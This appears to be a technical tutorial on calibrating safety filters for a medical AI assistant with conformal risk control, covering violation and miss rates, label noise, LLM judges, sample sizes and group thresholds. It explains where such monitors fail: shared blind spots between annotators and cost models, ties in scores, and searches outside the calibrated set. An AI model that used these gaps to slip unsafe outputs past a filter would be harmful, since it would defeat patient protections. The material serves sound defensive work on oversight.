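The unsafe share is easy to confuse with the violation rate. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps. Its loss is 1 when an action is both unsafe and executed, so the average loss is the violation rate. According to the paper, setting α to 0.01 ensures that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the bound applies to the share of all proposed actions, including those the safeguard blocks. If the safeguard lets half of them through, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which describes a system that writes control software from plain-language requirements, makes this distinction explicit. Its guarantee limits how often the system issues a controller that breaks the requirements, not the share of issued controllers that break them.

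A low violation rate may also just mean that unsafe answers are rare, because

violation rate = P(U = 1) × miss rate

A filter that accepts everything can meet a violation target in this way, but its miss rate is 100%. The miss rate is therefore the better measure of the filter itself, and it is more stable when the share of unsafe answers changes. With τ = 0, the filter in the table misses 25% of unsafe answers. If harder questions raised the unsafe share of π₀'s answers from 10% to 30%, and the new unsafe answers had similar costs to the old ones, the miss rate would stay at 25% while the violation rate tripled to 7.5%. The drawback is that the miss rate can be estimated only from the 20 unsafe answers in the sample.

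Lowering τ from 1 to −2 cuts the violation rate by 80% but CVaR, which reflects severity, by only 57%, because the two unsafe answers that remain are the most severe of the ten accepted at τ = 1. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR to a single quantile, which doesn't reflect how severe the cases beyond it are. In this example, the 95th percentile of severity is zero at every threshold in the table, since at least 190 of the 200 cases end in a safe answer or no answer.

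### Choosing α

Over a million questions, even a small percentage means many unsafe answers. The next table shows how many each target allows, on average, if 10% of π₀'s answers are unsafe and the filter accepts three quarters of all answers.

| α | Limit on violation rate | Limit on miss rate | Limit on unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 37,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
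| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 750 |

Whether 10,000 unsafe answers are tolerable depends on how they affect patients and on what patients would do without the assistant. Gans separates prediction, which a model can supply, from judgment about the errors, which the decision-maker must supply. For a medical assistant, the hospital responsible for the harm should make that judgment, within any limits regulators set, rather than the engineers who built the filter.

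To choose α, the hospital can start from the trade-off in the 200 answers. Lowering τ from 1 to 0 blocks five more unsafe answers and 25 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if sending an unsafe answer is more than five times as bad as withholding a safe one. Lowering it from 0 to −1 blocks two more unsafe answers and 48 more safe ones, a ratio of 24, and from −1 to −2 the ratio is 59. A hospital that considers an unsafe answer 30 times as bad would stop at −1, where the violation rate is 1.5%, and could use that rate as its α. It should make this choice on a separate pilot sample, because the standard bounds require α to be fixed in advance and can fail if the hospital adjusts it after seeing which value makes the calibrated filter look useful.

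The hospital must also choose how strong a guarantee it needs. Conformal risk control limits the average risk over all possible calibration sets, so the risk at a threshold chosen from one unlucky set can exceed α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this with a high-probability guarantee, which keeps the true risk within the target for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The paper suggests the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be serious and labels are plentiful, since it gives a stricter threshold and typically needs more labels. With 300 labels, even the weaker guarantee can hold the violation rate to 0.1% only if the filter rejects everything.

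### When annotators miss unsafe answers

All these calculations treat the physicians' labels as correct. Let V be the true violation rate, A the share of answers the filter accepts, m the share of unsafe answers that annotators label safe, and f the share of safe answers that they label unsafe. If their mistakes don't depend on the answer's cost, the violation rate according to their labels is

V_obs = (1 − m)V + f(A − V)

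When f is zero, V = V_obs/(1 − m). If annotators miss 30% of unsafe answers, a filter that holds V_obs at 5% has a true violation rate of about 7.1%, and the developer would have to calibrate to 3.5% to meet the 5% target. Estimating m requires a more careful second review of a random sample that includes answers labelled safe, because reviewing only flagged answers would never reveal a miss.

If annotators miss unsafe answers at a rate that doesn't depend on cost, the estimated miss rate stays unbiased, because the same fraction of unsafe answers is lost above and below τ. But annotators and cost models may well make the same mistakes, since a fluent answer that omits a warning can fool both. Suppose annotators miss four of the 20 unsafe answers in the table, and all four are among the five that the filter accepts at τ = 0. They then see one violation in 200 instead of five, so the apparent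 violation rate is 0.5% rather than 2.5%, although they missed only 20% of the unsafe answers.

Random mistakes usually have the opposite effect, because there are many more safe answers to mislabel. At τ = 0, the filter accepts 145 safe answers and five unsafe ones. If annotators flip 5% of all labels at random, about seven of the safe answers are labelled unsafe, and V_obs rises from 2.5% to 6%. A developer who calibrates to these labels will choose a stricter filter than necessary.

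Experiments with random flips show the same pattern. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a filter for claims made by a model that describes images. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels cut the test risk from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a target of 10%, but the system abstained 77% of the time instead of 25%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels on a multiple-choice science test reduced the share of questions the system answered from 85% to 8.5%. A medical assistant that answered so few questions would be almost useless, though the paper calls this graceful degradation.

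These tests leave out the mistakes that matter most for safety. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied sets of possible labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. When they calibrated with a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 on roughly 5% of images, the sets contained the true label about 93% of the time. But when they relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common one, the rate fell below 90%. They give the example of medical annotators marking rare abnormal cases as normal, which is the same kind of mistake as labelling a rare unsafe answer safe.

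### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about the same case, so there is no obvious mistake. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied this in videos of gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, surgeons should establish the "critical view of safety" by clearing away enough tissue to be sure which structures they are about to cut. An automated check either confirms that view or prompts the surgeon to keep verifying. A false confirmation is like an accepted unsafe answer, so the false-confirmation rate among videos with an inadequate view corresponds to the miss rate.

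The data consisted of 1,000 videos, each judged by three experts from a pool of 20. Xiang and colleagues used 700 videos for development and fixed the models, thresholds and main analyses before downloading the labels for the other 300. They called a video disputed if it was inadequate by the panel's majority judgments but one expert had passed it.

A standard conformal threshold with α = 10% came close to its target overall, falsely confirming 25 of 238 inadequate test videos (10.5%). But it confirmed eight of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the other 199 (8.5%). A model that learns from experts tends to give higher scores to videos that some experts would pass, so these videos account for much of the permitted error.

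The alternative rule tests each candidate threshold separately on all inadequate videos, on disputed ones, and on groups defined by country and equipment vendor. It also limits confirmations that come before the view is visible. For each group, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 10%, and rejects the threshold if that probability exceeds 10% for any group. It then uses the most permissive threshold that passes. Only calibration uses the experts' votes, so the check can run during an operation, when no votes exist.

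This rule falsely confirmed two of the 39 disputed videos and seven of the 238 inadequate ones. With so few disputed videos, the upper confidence bound on the rule's error rate for them was 15%, so the test doesn't show that the rule met its 10% limit. The rule also confirmed only 10% of adequate videos on time, down from 35%. Most test videos were inadequate, so although the rule confirmed just 3% of those, seven of its 15 confirmations were false. On the development data, no threshold could be certified to keep the share of confirmations that were false at or below 30%.

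Xiang and colleagues also prove that, if panels are drawn at random from a larger pool of experts, less noisy models make more errors on disputed cases at the same average error rate. Their evidence for this trend is weaker. Across 11 models, accuracy and errors on disputed cases had a correlation of 0.89, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two models made more errors on disputed cases.

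The result for the standard threshold is a good reason for the medical developer to keep each physician's verdict, not just the majority's, so that it can check the miss rate on answers the physicians disagreed about. A stricter target would need more such answers. Xiang and colleagues consider a 10% target lax for a check before clipping, but their 135 disputed development videos were too few to certify a 1% target.

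### Adding a model's judgments

A language model can judge 10,000 answers at a much lower cost than physicians can. But treating its labels as physicians' labels would bring back label error on a larger scale, so recent methods use a small set of human labels to measure and correct the model's mistakes.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a policy's unsafe rate is below α. From the human labels, they estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe answers it flags. A policy with an unsafe rate of exactly α would then have

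expected flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

They subtract a margin for sampling error and certify the policy only if the judge flags less than the result.

When failures are rare, the margin can cancel the benefit of using the judge. Suppose physicians find six unsafe answers among 300, and the judge flags five of those six and 29 of the 294 safe ones. At those rates, the judge would be expected to flag 13.5% of the answers from a policy that is unsafe α = 5% of the time. With another 10,000 judged answers and an allowed 5% chance of wrongly certifying a policy, the margin lowers the cut-off to about 10.5%. A policy that is unsafe 2% of the time would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 11.3% of its answers. The physicians' labels alone would have been enough to certify it, since a policy with a 5% unsafe rate would give six or fewer unsafe answers in 300 less than 1% of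 the time. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers would have to flag fewer than about one in 200 safe answers to improve on the physicians' labels alone here.

Their method did better than using human labels alone when the judge was reliable, including on responses from the Safe RLHF dataset. It assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets. Feng and colleagues warn that the method's normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and they leave disagreement among human annotators about safety to future work.

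In their experiments, variants of prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually did better still. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano use PPI to set thresholds. For a given τ, the estimated risk is

judge's average loss on the unlabelled answers + (humans' average loss − judge's average loss) on the labelled answers

The second part corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on the judge. In the example with six unsafe answers, if the filter accepts everything, the standard error from physicians' labels alone is about 0.8 percentage points. Adding the judge that wrongly flags 29 safe answers raises it to about 1.8. A judge that caught the same five unsafe answers but wrongly flagged only one safe answer would reduce it to about 0.5, which would otherwise take roughly 800 physician labels. The method requires the labelled and unlabelled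 answers to be independent draws from the same distribution, so physicians' labels of π₀'s answers can't correct a judge's labels of a different policy's answers.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) adds synthetic data, which can include a model's labels, to a small real calibration set. The user chooses a target and a looser guardrail, such as 5% and 10%. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), how far the risk can exceed the target depends on the distance between the synthetic and real loss distributions. A hospital that doesn't know this distance should treat the guardrail as the guaranteed limit and choose it as carefully as it would choose α.

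A more cautious approach is to use the model's labels only before the final calibration, for example to improve the cost model. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) recommends reserving a set of trusted labels for that step, so that errors in the synthetic labels can't invalidate the average guarantee. The judge can also decide only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which uses human labels to limit the error rate among the cases the judge decides. Physicians would then spend their time on the answers the judge is least confident about, but those answers wouldn't be a random sample, so the developer would still need a separate random sample to set τ.

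## Computing the threshold from the labels

Suppose physicians label 199 randomly sampled responses from π₀ and find 40 of them unsafe, and the hospital has set a risk target of 5%. These are the ten lowest costs among the 40 unsafe responses, invented for this example:

```
-2.4   -1.9   -1.5   -1.1   -0.8   -0.6   -0.3   -0.1   0.2   0.4
```

If the hospital wants to limit the violation rate, conformal risk control gives τ = 0.4, and the filter accepts nine of the unsafe responses. If the hospital wants to limit the miss rate instead, τ is −1.9, and the filter accepts one unsafe response.

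### The rule

Let Lᵢ(τ) be the loss on labelled response i when the threshold is τ. For the violation rate, the loss is 1 if the response is unsafe and its cost is below τ, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

[L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the highest loss that a single response can cause. Here n is 199, B is 1 and α is 0.05, so the losses can add up to at most 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9. The threshold is therefore the tenth-lowest unsafe cost, because a filter that accepts only costs below it lets through exactly nine unsafe responses. The 159 safe responses affect the result only by increasing n, but physicians still have to read them to find the 40 unsafe ones.

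The rule works for any loss that has an upper limit and never falls as τ rises. The violation loss qualifies, because raising τ never makes the filter reject something it accepted before. There must also be some threshold at which the loss is certain to be at most α. A threshold that rejects everything meets this requirement, because it allows no violations.

The loss can also reflect severity. If physicians rate each unsafe response from 1 to 10, the loss for accepting one can be its rating, with B = 10. A hospital that limits the average loss to 0.2 per question could accept unsafe responses with a total severity of up to 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Without the correction, the limit would be 39.8. The correction is larger than before because the next response could have a severity of 10.

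*CORA*, the safeguard for phone agents, accepts scores equal to the threshold as well as those below it. Accepting ties makes almost no difference when scores are continuous, but it can matter a great deal when they are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose nine unsafe responses score 3 or less, and 15 score exactly 4. The formula gives a threshold of 4 whether or not the filter accepts ties. A filter that accepts only scores below 4 lets through nine unsafe responses, or 4.5% of the 199, while one that also accepts 4 lets through 24, or 12%.

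### Why the bound holds

Suppose a physician has labelled the next response too, so the developer knows all 200 losses. Let τ* be the highest threshold at which the 200 losses average at most 5%. At τ*, at most ten of the 200 responses are both unsafe and accepted. Rearranging the responses wouldn't change τ*, and under exchangeability the next response is equally likely to be any of the 200. The probability that it is both unsafe and accepted is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%.

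The developer doesn't actually know the last loss, so the rule replaces it with the worst possible value, B. This can only raise the average, so the rule's threshold, τ̂, is never higher than τ*. And since the loss never falls as τ rises, the next response's loss at τ̂ is no greater than its loss at τ*:

E[Lₙ₊₁(τ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(τ*)] ≤ α

The left-hand inequality relies on a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to some losses that don't. The right-hand inequality relies on exchangeability. If a different policy writes the next response, it is no longer equally likely to be any of the 200, and the developer would have to reweight the labelled cases to repair the proof.

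The proof doesn't assume that the cost model is accurate. If its scores were random, the violation rate would still average 5%, but the filter would accept only about a quarter of the responses, whether safe or unsafe. One response in five is unsafe, so the unsafe responses it accepted would make up about 5% of all responses. A better cost model lets the filter accept more of the safe responses under the same bound.

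The rule is also only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and losses without shared jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). For losses of 0 or 1 with continuous scores, the expected loss is at most 1/(n + 1) below α, which is half a percentage point with 199 labels. Both lower bounds assume that the filter has enough unsafe responses to reject.

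### Using only the unsafe responses

To bound the miss rate, the developer applies the same rule to the unsafe responses and leaves out the safe ones. Let m be the number of unsafe responses in the calibration set. The loss is 1 whenever the filter accepts one of them, so the condition becomes

(unsafe responses accepted + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

The threshold τ is the k-th lowest unsafe cost, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down and m is the number of unsafe responses. With α = 0.05 and m = 40, α(m + 1) is 2.05, so k = 2 and τ = −1.9, and the filter accepts one of the 40 unsafe responses.

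Without the correction, the developer would accept two of the 40 unsafe responses, which is exactly 5%. The threshold would then be the third-lowest unsafe cost, and by exchangeability a new unsafe response would fall below it with probability 3/41, or 7.3%. In the violation-rate example, the correction made no difference because ten out of 199 is slightly more than 5%.

This is the quantile method, the older and better-known form of conformal prediction. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use it for robots that plan their movements from camera images. They collect actions known to lead to failure, keep them out of training, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score among them. In a simulated navigation task, they calibrated three filter designs to the same limit on the miss rate. The design with a separate network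 trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it. All three designs had the same guarantee, which doesn't cover how many safe actions a filter refuses.

In the hospital's example, a fifth of π₀'s responses are unsafe, so a 5% limit on the miss rate is about as strict as a 1% limit on the violation rate.

### The smallest usable calibration set

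Even if the filter accepts no unsafe response in the calibration set, the left side of the rule is still B/(n + 1). The rule can therefore accept anything only if

n ≥ B/α − 1

For losses of 0 or 1, a 5% target requires at least 19 labels, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With 98 labels and a 1% target, the adjusted average loss is at least 1/99, or 1.01%, so the filter has to reject every response even if physicians found nothing wrong with any of the 98 labeled responses.

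With 99 labels, the filter must reject every unsafe response in the calibration set. The threshold is then the lowest cost that the cost model assigns to any unsafe response, so one badly misjudged unsafe response could force the filter to reject nearly everything. With 299 labels and the same target, the filter can accept two unsafe responses, so a single misjudged one no longer determines the threshold.

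If the target is a miss rate, only unsafe responses count toward these numbers. Finding 99 of them takes about 495 labels if 20% of responses are unsafe, and about 990 if 10% are. For severity ratings with B = 10, a limit of 0.2 on the average loss needs at least 49 labels, and a limit of 0.02 needs at least 499.

Several responses from one conversation shouldn't count as separate labels. A patient who phrases one question confusingly may phrase the next one confusingly too, so unsafe answers may come in clusters. *CORA* divides its data into blocks because the actions within one phone task are similarly related. The simplest precaution for the medical assistant is to sample conversations at random and label one response from each.

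### What an average guarantee leaves open

The proof averages over the choice of calibration set as well as over the next response, but a hospital usually draws one calibration set and then uses the resulting threshold for months. If 100 hospitals with the same assistant and mix of patients each labeled their own 199 responses, their thresholds would differ. So would their true violation rates, which are the rates they would find if physicians could label every response the assistant might give.

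To see how much these rates vary, we can rank all of π₀'s possible responses, with the unsafe ones first, from lowest to highest cost, and the safe ones after them. Each response's position is the share of responses ahead of it, a number between 0 and 1. If costs are continuous, the positions of 199 randomly sampled responses behave like 199 random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the cost of the sampled response with the tenth-lowest position. The responses ahead of it are the unsafe ones that the threshold accepts, so its position equals the true violation rate.

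The tenth-lowest of 199 random numbers follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, which has a mean of 10/200, or 5%, and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. This assumes the sample contains at least ten unsafe responses, which is almost certain when a fifth of responses are unsafe. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) connects the Beta result to work on tolerance regions from the 1940s.

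The probability that a hospital's true violation rate exceeds some value v equals the probability of at most nine successes in 199 independent trials, each with success probability v. For v = 5%, that is 46%, so about 46 of the 100 hospitals would exceed their 5% target. About five would have a violation rate above 7.8%, and about five would have one below 2.8%. All of them followed the rule correctly, and the average rate across hospitals is 5%, as guaranteed.

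The miss-rate threshold is even less certain because it depends on only 40 responses. Its true miss rate follows a Beta(2, 39) distribution across calibration sets, so the rate exceeds 5% for about 40% of sets and 11.3% for one in twenty.

Increasing the number of labels to 1,999 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 percentage points, but nearly half of hospitals would still be above 5%, most of them only slightly. In Vovk's experiments with a spam filter, eight runs with different random seeds, each with 999 calibration messages and a 5% target, had error rates from 4.1% to 7.7% on 1,000 test messages. Some of that variation comes from the test messages rather than the calibration.

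Whether the average guarantee is good enough depends on how often the developer recalibrates. If a company draws 199 new labels every month, and the assistant and patient population don't change, its violation rate over a year would be close to 5%, because high and low months would largely cancel out. A hospital that calibrates once has no other months to offset a high rate, so it should ask for a guarantee about its own threshold.

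### Guarantees for a single calibration set

A high-probability guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold:

P(true risk at τ̂ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5%, we would expect at most five of the 100 hospitals to exceed their target. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, achieve this by calculating an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then choosing the highest τ for which the bound is below α at τ and at every stricter threshold.

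The recommended bound for losses of 0 or 1 is the exact binomial bound. If the filter accepts k unsafe responses out of n labelled ones, the bound is the highest true violation rate at which it would accept k or fewer with probability at least δ. In the example, four accepted unsafe responses give an upper bound of 4.5%, and five give 5.2%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The filter can therefore accept only four, instead of the nine allowed by conformal risk control, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to −0.8.

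The procedure can try many thresholds on the same data without the usual correction for repeated chances at a lucky result, because the risk rises steadily with τ. At some threshold, the true violation rate is exactly 5%. The procedure can choose a laxer threshold only if the confidence bound at this one was below 5%, and so below the true rate. That happens for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

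With four accepted unsafe responses, the true violation rate follows a Beta(5, 195) distribution. It averages 2.5% and exceeds 5% for only 2.7% of calibration sets. The hospital pays for this extra confidence with safe responses that the filter rejects. The last column of this table is invented, like the costs:

| Guarantee | τ | Unsafe responses accepted (of 40) | Safe responses accepted (of 159) |
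|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate of 5%, on average | 0.4 | 9 | 131 |
| Violation rate of 5%, with 95% confidence | −0.8 | 4 | 88 |
| Miss rate of 5%, on average | −1.9 | 1 | 31 |

The table has no row for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence because 40 unsafe responses are too few. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 40 with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so catching all 40 doesn't establish with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

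In general, a filter that accepts no unsafe response in the calibration set has shown that its risk is at most α with confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

This gives the smallest calibration sets for 95% confidence:

| Target | Labels for an average guarantee | Labels for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The developer with 300 verdicts therefore has just enough to certify a violation rate of 1%, provided that the filter rejects every response the physicians called unsafe. The next table shows how many unsafe responses the filter can accept in the calibration set under each kind of guarantee:

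| Labels and target | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 199 labels, 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 300 labels, 5% | 14 | 8 |
| 300 labels, 1% | 2 | 0 |
| 1,999 labels, 5% | 99 | 83 |

The stronger guarantee reduces the number of permitted errors by more than half with 199 labels, but by only about a sixth with 1,999. A developer who can collect the larger set has little reason to settle for the average guarantee.

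The choice of confidence bound also affects how many labels are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed risk. With 199 labels and δ = 5%, that adds 8.7 percentage points, so no filter could meet a 5% target even if it accepted no unsafe responses. Certifying 5% this way would take 600 labels and certifying 1% would take 14,979, compared with 59 and 299 with the exact bound. Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding version only as an illustration.

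The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to severity ratings. Bates and colleagues recommend a different bound for these, one that is tighter when losses vary little. They also show why the scale needs a maximum. If losses could be arbitrarily large, any upper bound valid for every distribution would have to be infinite at least 95% of the time, because the data can't rule out an extremely rare, extremely harmful response.

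These bounds assume that the labelled responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires only that they be exchangeable, but the difference is small for a large random sample from a patient log.

### Testing each threshold

The method of Bates and colleagues requires a risk that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, so it cannot be used for the unsafe share of accepted responses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. The p-value is the largest probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if that hypothesis were true. A small enough p-value certifies the threshold.

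For the violation rate in the example, a threshold that accepts four unsafe responses has a p-value of 2.7%, and one that accepts five has a p-value of 6.4%. A confidence level of 95% requires a p-value of at most 5%, so the limit is again four unsafe responses. Learn then Test also gives a general-purpose p-value for any loss between 0 and 1. It is less precise than the exact binomial p-value and would allow only three unsafe responses here.

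If the developer tests many thresholds, one of them may pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 candidates, each p-value must be at most 0.25%, and the filter can accept only two unsafe responses. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. If the order starts with the strictest threshold, the filter can accept up to four unsafe responses, as with the confidence-bound method. If several thresholds pass, the developer can choose among them by any criterion, including how many safe responses they accept, and the guarantee still holds.

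Limiting the unsafe share takes more data because only accepted responses count. If a threshold accepts 150 of the 199 responses and two of those are unsafe, the p-value for a 5% limit on the unsafe share is 1.8%. With three, it is 5.5%. The filter can therefore accept at most two unsafe responses, while a 5% limit on the violation rate allows four.

The order of testing also matters more for the unsafe share. A very strict threshold that accepts 40 responses, all of them safe, has a p-value of 13%. If testing started there, it would stop immediately without certifying any threshold, even though a laxer one might pass. Passing requires at least 59 accepted responses, so the developer should use a pilot sample to choose a starting threshold that is likely to accept many more. Learn then Test also allows several starting thresholds, with δ divided among them.

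*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how testing many candidates can increase the number of calibration images needed. The study set thresholds for when an image classifier should answer, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among the images it accepted. It tested five reliability scores, with 21 candidate thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set. A Bonferroni correction across all 315 combinations limited the error probability for each to about 0.016%. As a result, even a threshold with no errors had to accept at least 171 calibration images to pass, compared with 59 without the correction.

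With 250 labels, two of the five scores had no threshold that could be certified. With 1,000, the score based on prediction entropy accepted 85% of test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. This error was less than half the permitted 5% because the bound had to allow for chance variation across all 315 combinations. The study used one dataset and trained the classifier only once, so it is better evidence of how conservative the correction is than of which score is best.

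### Separate thresholds for groups of prompts

Under the cost model C′, a filter could meet an overall limit of 5% and still give pregnant women no protection. The remedy is to sort prompts into groups and calibrate each group with only its own labels. If the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee then holds on average within each group. For C′, separate thresholds would solve the problem completely, because a threshold of 1 separates the fever answers and a threshold of −2 separates the isotretinoin answers, so the unknown offset between the two prompts no longer matters. But the problem remains in any group whose prompts have different offsets.

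The miss-rate rule already works this way, with the unsafe responses as the group. Vovk tested grouping by label on the spam data. When he calibrated all messages together, the error rate averaged 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Calibrating the two classes separately changed the averages to 5.10% for legitimate email and 5.15% for spam.

A filter can choose a threshold by group only if it can identify the group before sending the response. For example, it can group questions by topic, but not responses by whether they are unsafe. The rule that assigns groups must also be fixed before calibration, but it needn't be accurate, because the guarantee applies to the groups the rule produces. If a topic classifier mistakes some fever questions for skin questions, the guarantee for "skin" covers those fever questions too. If a question belongs to two groups, the filter can use the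 lower threshold, since lowering τ never increases the violation rate.

The main drawback of setting a separate threshold for each group is that it requires more labels. Suppose the developer's 300 responses are split equally among internal medicine, paediatrics and women's health. With a 5% target and the average guarantee, the filter can accept four unsafe responses in each group of 100, or 12 in total, compared with 14 for a single threshold. That difference is small, but the results also become less reliable. For one calibration set in twenty, the true violation rate in a given group would exceed 8.9%, compared with 7.2% for the single threshold.

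With a 95% guarantee for each group, the filter can accept only one unsafe response per group, or three in total instead of eight. To be 95% confident that all three groups meet the target at once, the hospital has to divide δ by three, and the filter can then accept no unsafe responses.

A single threshold that passes the test in every group is less demanding. The hospital can then test each group at the full 5%, because a threshold too lax for one group passes only if that group's own test wrongly succeeds. The filter could accept one unsafe response in each group and still give 95% confidence for all three together. Xiang and colleagues tested their thresholds for gallbladder surgery this way. But the group with the worst scores determines the threshold for everyone, so this approach wouldn't help with C′, where no single threshold works.

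Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 calibration cases. Ten groups of that size would need about 1,000 labels to limit the violation rate. Limiting the miss rate can require more. A 5% limit requires at least 19 unsafe responses in each group, or about 190 labels per group if one response in ten is unsafe. The developer should therefore set separate thresholds only for groups with good reason to expect different risks, such as pregnant patients or parents of young infants.

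### Why no method can cover every prompt

Smaller groups give more specific guarantees. The most specific guarantee would cover each prompt individually, so whatever a patient asked, the probability that the filter accepted an unsafe response to that question would be at most 5%. No useful filter can offer this guarantee without further assumptions.

To see why, suppose a prompt x is so rare that it almost certainly doesn't appear in the calibration set. Either all of π₀'s responses to x are safe or all are unsafe, with the wording, the costs and everything about other prompts the same in both cases. The calibration set looks the same in both cases, so the developer sets the same threshold and the filter accepts the same share of responses to x. It may accept at most 5% of them if they are all unsafe, so it must also reject at least 95% of them when they are all safe.

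The same argument applies to every rare prompt. Most prompts are rare because patients word their questions differently, so a filter with this guarantee would reject nearly everything. It would do no better than accepting one response in twenty at random.

Vovk proves the corresponding result for conformal prediction. A method that guarantees its accuracy for every individual input, whatever the data distribution, must usually list every possible label or, when predicting a number, give an infinitely wide range. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), later work has found that even weaker versions of this guarantee are hard to achieve.

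The result has an exception for prompts that recur. If many patients ask exactly the same question, the developer can sample responses to it and calibrate a threshold for that question alone. This requires at least 19 labelled responses for a 5% target with the average guarantee.

For all other prompts, the developer has to assume something about how risk varies. A common assumption is that similar prompts have similar risks, so labels for one are informative about the other. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) notes that, with enough data, methods based on this assumption can come close to a guarantee for each prompt. But two medical questions can differ by a single word, such as "pregnant", and have very different safe answers. If the method treats them as similar, its threshold can be far too lax for one of them, and the 300 labels may not reveal the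 mistake.

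## Calibrated thresholds as filters on a fixed model

The guarantee is most secure when the same fixed policy generates both the labelled responses and the responses to be filtered. Researchers have tested calibrated thresholds in roughly this setting on toxic text, harmful advice, phone actions and a simulated robot. The filters mostly met their risk targets, but some had to refuse or defer far more often than others to meet them.

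### The worst response that passes

Chen and colleagues filter several responses to each prompt and limit CVaR, the average severity in the worst cases. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. For each calibration prompt, sample responses from the language model and remove near-duplicates and low-quality text. The rest form the candidate set.
2. Collect a human rating of the harm in every candidate.
3. For each possible τ, keep the candidates with a machine score below τ and record the worst human rating among them. If none passes, the system declines to respond and the rating is 0.
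4. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound.
5. Use Bates and colleagues' rule to choose the highest τ for which the bound stays within α.

Suppose the medical assistant writes five answers about the feverish baby, with these invented scores:

| Machine score | Human rating of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.12 | 0.0 |
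| 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 |

Two answers pass at τ = 0.15, and their worst rating is 0.1. Raising τ to 0.25 lets a third answer pass, which increases the worst rating to 0.7.

The rating of the answer the assistant sends can't be higher than the worst rating in the set of passing answers. Replacing each prompt's worst rating with the rating of the answer sent therefore can't raise the CVaR. The developer can send the shortest passing answer, a random one or the one with the highest reward, and can change this rule after calibration without collecting new labels. The protection doesn't cover answers outside the calibrated set, such as one found by a longer search for high reward.

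The worst rating also never falls as τ rises, as the method requires, but the rating of the answer sent can fall. If the assistant sends the most detailed passing answer, and the more detailed answers here have higher machine scores, it sends the answer rated 0.7 when τ = 0.25 but the one rated 0.2 when τ = 0.4.

This protection makes the threshold stricter. If 20 candidates pass and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a randomly chosen one is unsafe 1% of the time, but 18% of prompts have at least one unsafe candidate. Physicians would also have to rate every candidate, so 300 prompts with 20 candidates each would take 6,000 ratings. A developer who has already chosen a selection rule can label only the answer that rule would send, as *Calibrate What You SHIP* recommends. Because that answer's loss can fall as τ rises, the developer may need a method such as Learn then Test.

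### A test with simulated human ratings

Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text, and generated 40 responses to each with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They kept at most 32 responses per prompt, used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold, and tested it on the other 40%.

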